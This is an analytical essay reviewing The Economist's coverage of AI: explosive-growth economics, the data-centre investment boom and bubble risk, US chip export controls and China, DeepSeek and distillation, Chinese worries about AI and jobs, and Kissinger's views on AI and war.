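In July 2025 The Economist devoted its cover to the economics of superintelligence. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, the leader, "The economics of superintelligence", argued that Silicon Valley's forecasts needed thinking through, even by readers who did not think them likely to be right. A briefing, *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025), sets out the economics. The Society of Professional Economists credits it to Henry Curr of The Economist.

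The world economy grew by an average of 2.8% a year in the 20th century, a rate that doubles output in about 25 years. AI's evangelists expect AGI to raise growth to 20-30% a year. At 20%, output doubles in 3.8 years and grows about 95-fold in 25 years.

The argument starts with automating production. Normally a firm that keeps adding machines without adding workers gets less and less from each new one. If machines can replace the workers, that limit goes away and the economy can grow just by building more machines. The briefing explains that this is not enough for an explosion in growth, drawing on *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models. In the simplest version, each dollar of capital produces *A* dollars of output a year and people reinvest a share *s* of it, so the economy grows at *s* × *A*, ignoring wear and tear. If a dollar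 of capital yields 30 cents a year and people reinvest a quarter of that, the economy grows at a very fast but constant 7.5% a year.

For growth to keep accelerating, AI must also improve technology, raising *A*. More output then pays for more computing power, which allows more research, which raises output again. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Human researchers are slowed by having to master ever more material before they reach the frontier, and the hope is that AGI would not have this problem.

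In a model by Epoch AI, a research group, annual growth passes 20% once AI can automate about a third of tasks, and then keeps rising. Anson Ho of Epoch told the newspaper that the model was "definitely wrong", but that it was hard to tell why. Economists think it overstates firms' incentive to invest in research, because much of the benefit goes to others, while AI companies think it understates how much AI will improve itself. The model also put the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25trn, more than a fifth of world output, which is a reason to be cautious about the model.

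Wages depend on how completely AI can replace people. Nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to run an AI that does the same job, so if AI can do everything, that cost caps wages and the cap falls as the technology improves. If people keep an advantage in some tasks, the pay for those tasks could soar, even as wages shrink as a share of a faster-growing economy. Plumbers and nannies might also do well, because the newly rich would want their services. Manufactured goods could become almost free while child care and restaurant meals became more expensive, so a former office worker who became a nanny might struggle to afford child care.

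Interest rates would rise sharply, because firms would want to invest huge sums while people who expected to be rich would have little reason to save. The standard formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, is *r* = *ρ* + *θg*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is growth, *ρ* measures impatience and *θ* measures how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time. With *ρ* at 1% and growth at 20%, the interest rate is 21% if *θ* is 1, and 41% if *θ* is 2.

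This makes the effect on share prices unclear. A share is worth roughly next year's dividend divided by *r* − *g*, which equals *ρ* + (*θ* − 1)*g*. Faster growth therefore lowers share prices if *θ* is above 1 and raises them if it is below 1. Macroeconomists tend to believe it is above 1, while finance professors tend to believe it is below. Land has a fixed supply, but its price is also sensitive to interest rates; the briefing's example is refinancing a mortgage at 30%. Indebted governments would collect more tax but pay far more interest.

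Bond investors were not expecting any of this. Yields had on average fallen rather than risen around the release of new AI models. In 2023 the newspaper had cited similar evidence as a reason to expect modest effects, along with Robert Fogel's finding that without railways America would have reached its income of January 1890 only three months later. In 2025 the market evidence was much the same, but the newspaper trusted it less and warned that investors might be in for a big surprise, since forecasters had so often underestimated AI.

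The briefing also reports several replies to the explosion theory. Acemoglu estimated that AI would add no more than 1-2% to global GDP over a decade, but he assumed, partly from 2023 research, that it could do only about 5% of tasks more cheaply than people. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that the stronger AI becomes, the more other things hold it back, such as energy, regulation and sluggish institutions. In 2017 Philippe Aghion and colleagues argued that even a superintelligence might run out of ideas, because getting better at finding ideas does not increase the number there are to find. They also argued that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve. Americans spent 43% of their incomes on food in 1909 and spend 11% today, so further improvements in farming now do less for the economy.

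Cowen's reply has held up best. AI has since proved several famous mathematical conjectures, so it can produce new ideas, as Altman predicted. But turning ideas into goods still takes power stations, permits and factories, and it is not yet clear that AI can speed those up.

James Joyner, a professor of security studies, was blunter in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*. He thought the growth explosion would be good for the economy but not for most of the people in it, and took little comfort in the prospect of jobs cooking and minding children for the rich. A reader added that cheap production does not guarantee cheap goods. If only a few firms can afford to build the best AI, they can keep prices high, as a drug company does with a patent. This is a real gap in the briefing's argument, because its prediction of nearly free goods depends on competition.

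### The $3trn investment boom

Two months later the newspaper ran a leader on the danger that a $3trn investment boom would go wrong. An Australian newspaper republished its analysis as *What if the AI bubble bursts*. The leading Western AI firms were earning revenue of about $50bn a year from the technology, while Morgan Stanley expected $2.9trn of investment in data centres between 2025 and 2028. The article describes the revenue as less than 2% of the investment, but this compares one year's revenue with four years' spending. Annual revenue was still only about 7% of the expected average annual investment.

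The Economist compared AI with ten past bubbles and judged that a crash would be worse than all but the three great railway busts of the 19th century. Bubbles do more damage when politicians inflate them, and governments had begun to promote their AI champions. The damage also depends on what a bubble leaves behind. The fibre-optic cables laid in the 1990s still carry video calls, but AI chips age quickly. The newspaper put the average life of an American tech firm's assets at nine years, compared with 15 for telecoms assets in the 1990s.

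It worried less about banks, which were financing little of the boom themselves. The main danger was that falling share prices would reduce household spending. Shares made up about 30% of American households' wealth, more than at the peak of the dotcom bubble, and consumers cut spending by about 14 cents for each dollar of financial wealth they lose. A loss of $10trn would therefore cut spending by $1.4trn, or 4-5% of America's GDP.

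The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble* takes a darker view of the financial links. The big cloud companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which are supposed to pay them for computing power, so the failure of either lab would hurt its backers both as investors and as suppliers. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in June 2026 that the world economy was unusually reliant on this one boom. The historian Ahamed (2026), who has written a book about America's railway boom of the 1870s, said he was "genuinely frightened" by the comparison between the two booms.

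By then one of the strongest pieces of evidence for a bubble, AI firms' low revenue, had weakened. In May 2026 the newspaper reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach $50bn by the end of June, as much as all the leading Western firms had been earning from AI the previous September. Demand had plainly grown very fast, though the revenue figure did not show whether Anthropic was profitable. Construction also continued, and Goldman Sachs estimated late in the year that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend.

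The Economist (2026) ran a leader in its August 8th 2026 issue headlined "Governments are making a dangerous bet on the AI boom". Several governments had large stakes in the boom. Gulf states were investing heavily, America had promised lighter regulation and help with infrastructure, and a presidential adviser in South Korea had proposed paying citizens a dividend from surplus tax revenue. If the newspaper is right that political bubbles are the worst kind, this involvement makes a crash more dangerous than it looked in 2025.

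Electricity is a further cost, which people pay whether or not they own shares. The $2.9trn forecast excludes energy. In its May leader, The Economist cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' share of peak electricity demand in America would rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027. It warned that as AI firms bid up the price of land and energy, people's wages would buy less, much as expensive food hurt workers in the Industrial Revolution. It nonetheless opposed slowing AI, while by July a growing number of House Democrats wanted a moratorium on data centres. Its 2023 article had blamed high energy costs on permitting and infrastructure, which suggests that it would rather see more power stations built.

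### Fearing a bubble and an explosion at once

The Economist can consistently fear both explosive growth from AI and losses for the people who invest in it. Railways were useful and still ruined investors. AI could do the same if the growth arrives after today's chips are obsolete, or if competition passes most of the gains to customers. Investors could lose money even if explosive growth came on time, because high interest rates might push share prices down.

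Investors in 2025 did not seem to expect explosive growth either. High share prices alongside low interest rates suggest that they were betting on a very profitable AI industry in a fairly normal economy. They could have been expecting too much from AI or too little.

It is harder to decide what governments should do when they do not know which of the two is coming. The newspaper's tax on above-normal profits works well in that case, since it raises a lot of money if AI firms become enormously rich and very little if they fail. Public ownership works badly, because a government that bought shares at the top of a bubble would lose money just as a crash was shrinking its tax revenue.

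## Its view of chips, China and military AI

The best AI models run on chips that very few firms can make, which gives governments a way to control AI that they lack for most software. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea supply much of the memory. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print tiny circuits with light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. A government that can block one of these steps can limit another country's computing power, or compute.

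America used this power in October 2022. As Lawfare explains, the new rules required a licence for any sale of advanced chips to China, and officials would normally refuse one. The rules also restricted shipments of the machines that make advanced chips, which affected firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The restrictions on machines covered only American ones, so America needed its allies to join in. The Economist reported that the Dutch and Japanese governments reluctantly agreed to similar measures, which would hurt ASML and several big Japanese firms. South Korea sent about half of its memory-chip exports to China, and Samsung and SK Hynix had invested billions of dollars in factories there. Both firms risked American penalties if they ignored the rules and Chinese penalties if they complied.

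Some opponents of chip bans still support limits on chipmaking machines. ITIF (2025), a technology think-tank in Washington, argues that banning chip sales speeds up China's own industry but calls the machines "a significant chokepoint in the near term". The distinction makes sense because a shortage of Nvidia chips creates customers for Chinese chipmakers, who can't meet that demand if they are short of machines.

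### A free-trade newspaper and export controls

The Economist has long accepted that American pressure helps China to build its own technology. In June 2024 it ran an article headlined "America's assassination attempt on Huawei is backfiring". Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips, had been under American sanctions for years. The article, as quoted by Econlib, reported that Huawei's first-quarter profit had risen by 564% to 19.7bn yuan ($2.7bn), largely because the company had replaced foreign technology with its own. The rise was from a low base, an implied profit of about 3bn yuan a year earlier, but the company had clearly survived.

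Even so, The Economist argued in a January 2025 leader that America should keep the chip bans. Al Majalla, a Saudi-owned magazine, ran the leader as *Chinese AI is catching up, posing a dilemma for Donald Trump*. The Economist noted that even the Biden administration, which had imposed the bans, admitted that they had not contained Chinese AI. It also expected China to find ways around a shortage of the best chips, but thought Chinese AI would surely be stronger with easy access to them. In the worst case, it argued, AI could be as deadly as nuclear weapons, and America would never ship an adversary the parts for a nuclear bomb, even if the adversary could get them elsewhere.

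Free-traders have often made exceptions for security. Adam Smith defended Britain's Navigation Acts, which restricted foreign shipping, because he thought defence mattered more than wealth. The comparison with nuclear parts is loose, because an AI chip can run a shopping assistant as well as help to design a weapon. A ban therefore also stops much harmless trade. Whether it is worth that loss depends on how likely the worst case is, and the leader included no estimate of this.

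The newspaper was much less keen on restricting sales to other countries. Joe Biden's draft "AI diffusion rule" would have decided which countries could get American AI technology, to draw them closer to America. The January leader wanted Trump to pare the rule back, because red tape might drive countries such as India and Indonesia towards Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 the newspaper ran another leader, "Donald Trump is right to ditch Joe Biden's chip-export rules". Two months later, as Trump loosened the limits on China itself, it ran "America is easing chip-export controls at exactly the wrong time".

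Trump had turned the controls into a source of revenue. In July 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, one of its weaker chips, in return for giving the American government 15% of the proceeds. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told the magazine that the backlash to the deal would probably discourage any further weakening. In December, four months after Miller's comment, Trump approved the more powerful H200 for a 25% cut, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. It is hard to find a security argument for such a fee, since it does not make dangerous chips any safer and there is no reason to control harmless ones. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, complained in Fortune (2025) that America was signalling that its security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

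The Economist called the H200 sales a "flawed plan to get China hooked on Nvidia chips" in a headline that December. Such sales are meant to give Chinese developers less reason to switch to Huawei's chips. But ITIF (2025), which supports selling the chips, reports that China banned its firms from buying Nvidia products in September 2025, soon after America allowed H20 sales. ITIF takes this as proof that the American ban had been doing what China wanted. It also suggests that American sales can do little to slow China's chip industry, because the Chinese government will protect it whether or not Nvidia's chips are available.

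There is decent evidence that the controls have slowed China. Oren Cass, an economist at the think-tank American Compass, says that since October 2022 America's share of AI computing power has risen from 51% to 74%, while China's has fallen from 33% to 14%. Some of that shift reflects how much American firms were spending anyway, and China may still have gained computing power, because the total was growing fast. But Liang Wenfeng, the boss of the Chinese AI firm DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was bans on advanced chips. "Money has never been the problem for us", he said, in a remark quoted by Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy.

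Critics reply that the controls have also cost American chipmakers revenue that would have paid for research, and have provoked China into restricting exports of rare earths, which many high-tech products need. An article from the Asia Society rejects the claim that the controls have backfired and argues that China's apparent acceleration in chipmaking is misleading.

Both sides could be right over different periods, since controls may leave China short of chips for several years and give it a stronger chip industry afterwards. Brookings discusses an argument that the right policy therefore depends on how AI develops. If superintelligence is within reach, America should tighten the controls as far as it can enforce them, because rivals would find superintelligence hard to copy quickly. If progress stalls, keeping the Chinese market may be worth more. The Economist's support for controls on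 China fits its growing belief that very capable AI is near, but a reader who expects AI to plateau has good reason to disagree.

### DeepSeek and cheap Chinese models

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In a leader that month, The Economist was struck by how little DeepSeek seemed to have spent. The firm had apparently trained an earlier model on 2,000 second-rate chips, whereas Meta had used 16,000 first-class ones for a model that DeepSeek's beat on some rankings. DeepSeek put the cost at under $6m, when American firms were spending tens of millions.

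The $6m covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The second-rate chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which America banned a year later. DeepSeek had shown that it could do a lot with weaker American chips, but not that it could do without American ones.

The Economist wrote in the leader that cheap training might upend the economics of the technology industry. Google's search engine was expensive to build but costs almost nothing per search, which helped Google dominate. Reasoning models reverse this, because they are getting cheaper to train but use a lot of electricity on each answer. Many firms and countries could then afford their own models. But The Economist added that a race to superintelligence might bring back winner-takes-all competition, and that China could win it.

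A week later the newspaper sounded much more cheerful. American technology firms had lost about $1trn in market value on January 27th, including $600bn at Nvidia, but *Consumers, government and even Apple will be winners* argued that cheaper AI was good for nearly everyone else. DeepSeek charged $1 per million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), against $15 for Anthropic. The article predicted that this would not reduce spending on AI, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something when it becomes more efficient. The investment boom that followed supports this prediction.

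The article also argued that AI would transform society only if it was cheap, widespread and not controlled by a single company or country. This is hard to reconcile with what the newspaper wrote in April 2026, when it considered whether vetted users should get the most dangerous models first. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so nobody can withdraw them or restrict them to trusted users. That freedom helps hackers as well as French start-ups, and the newspaper had celebrated the benefit to start-ups before it worried much about hackers.

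Chinese developers have stayed close behind their American rivals. In January 2025 the newspaper judged Alibaba's QwQ model to be less than three months behind America's best. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, but they still trailed the leading American models by some months. The newspaper was right that America could not take a long lead for granted, though China has not moved ahead.

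How Chinese firms kept up is in dispute. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). An American official told Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Economist had dismissed the issue in 2025, saying that R1 would be a ground-breaking innovation even if DeepSeek had used distillation to build it. That may be fair to R1, but how much firms rely on distillation matters more for the race, because a firm that relies mainly on it can follow closely and cheaply only after someone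 else has built a better model.

Chinese labs had also been renting restricted Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which explains some of their apparent success in innovating around the controls. In November 2026 America began to require licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot, one of China's leading labs, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this overseas access entirely, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

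### Why AI worries the Communist Party

In 2026 The Economist turned to the dangers that AI poses to China's own rulers. Its April 18th issue carried the article "Why China's government worries about AI", and the leader "Why AI is a risk to Communist China" came first in its August 8th issue.

According to *AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish summary of the August leader, the newspaper expects social tension in China if AI removes jobs faster than ageing removes workers. China's rulers want AI to spread quickly because the working-age population is shrinking. Haulage firms already need fewer lorry drivers, and AI helped to make most of the short television dramas that China produced in the first quarter of the year. The government has told local authorities and state firms to put thousands of humanoid robots to work by the end of the year. But youth unemployment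 is already about 15%, and more than 300m people do gig work.

The Economist thinks job losses from AI could be a particular problem for China. An authoritarian government can roll out a technology quickly, but its legitimacy depends on keeping society stable. Chinese economists have discussed taxing AI firms or paying some form of basic income, but Xi Jinping has opposed generous welfare. The Economist's answer to job losses in the West relies on taxes and a stronger safety-net, so by its reasoning China lacks the remedy for the disruption it faces.

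Other evidence suggests the worry is real. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks over the next decade. They put jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, but official statements have moved the same way. In July Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), interpreted this as a shift from saying AI might go wrong to saying it was going wrong.

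On October 23rd the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be prudent about how fast they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, says no body so senior had called so clearly for slower adoption before, although policy still strongly favours spreading the technology. This complicates the newspaper's argument a little, because the Communist Party can order firms to go slowly in a way few democracies could, but each delay also gives up some of the productivity an ageing country needs.

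Chinese officials seem less worried about AI escaping human control. When American AI bosses called for a slowdown in September, China dismissed the talk as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke. Thorbecke thought Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart. She urged China to work with other countries on the threats that both sides recognise.

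### Kissinger, the cold war and AI weapons

The Economist had asked Henry Kissinger about the problem of co-operation in 2023. Kissinger, who helped to open relations with China as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, spoke to the newspaper for more than eight hours shortly before his 100th birthday. Its podcast special, *Kissinger on avoiding world war*, covers his views on China, AI and American leadership.

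Kissinger thought America and China were heading for a confrontation because each had convinced itself that the other was a strategic danger. Fortune (2023) reports that he saw them as powers that in the past would inevitably have fought. Nuclear weapons had made such a war unthinkable, and he believed AI could become another means of wiping out mankind. The Economist's "Henry Kissinger explains how to avoid world war three" reports that he gave the two countries five to ten years to find a way to live together, because AI was advancing so fast.

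Kissinger proposed that an American president start with a private conversation, putting aside the usual list of grievances and telling his Chinese counterpart that their two countries were the greatest dangers to peace. The two leaders would then practise restraint without formally announcing it, according to a summary carried by Wenxuecity (2023), a Chinese-language website. Kissinger also wanted small steps towards arms control, with each side telling the other something about what its technology could do. L'Indipendente's *Henry Kissinger spiega come evitare uno scontro fatale tra USA e Cina* (2023) explains that on Taiwan he favoured the understanding Nixon and Mao Zedong had reached half a century earlier, under which China would not try to take the island by force. A war over Taiwan could also cut off much of the world's supply of AI computing power, because TSMC makes its best chips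 there.

These were Kissinger's ideas, but The Economist has since moved closer to them. In April 2026 it argued that AI safety would eventually require co-operation with China. The next month, before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, it published an article headlined "Artificial intelligence revives a cold-war-style dilemma" in print. According to 1news.az's *US, China and artificial intelligence*, the article reported that elites in both capitals were increasingly alarmed by the speed of AI's progress and that AI might join Taiwan and trade on the summit's agenda.

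The cold war is only a limited guide to an agreement on AI. America and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from space, but a model is a file that anyone can copy. Large data centres are easier to find, so any agreement would probably have to begin with chips. That would be awkward for America, which would be asking China to reveal its computing power while trying to reduce it.

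A June 2024 leader in The Economist, "AI will transform the character of warfare", warned that the technology would make war faster and more opaque, and perhaps less stable. Speed makes human control harder. Having a person approve each strike, or supervise a weapon that chooses its own targets and step in when something goes wrong, offers little protection if that person has only seconds to decide.

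The Economist has nonetheless wanted armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and in January 2025 it urged America to reform defence procurement for that purpose. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic in 2026 for refusing to allow uses such as fully autonomous weapons, the newspaper objected to the punishment, a narrower position than demanding that a human approve every strike. The Pentagon's own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, not human approval of every strike, and leaves commanders much room to decide what is appropriate.
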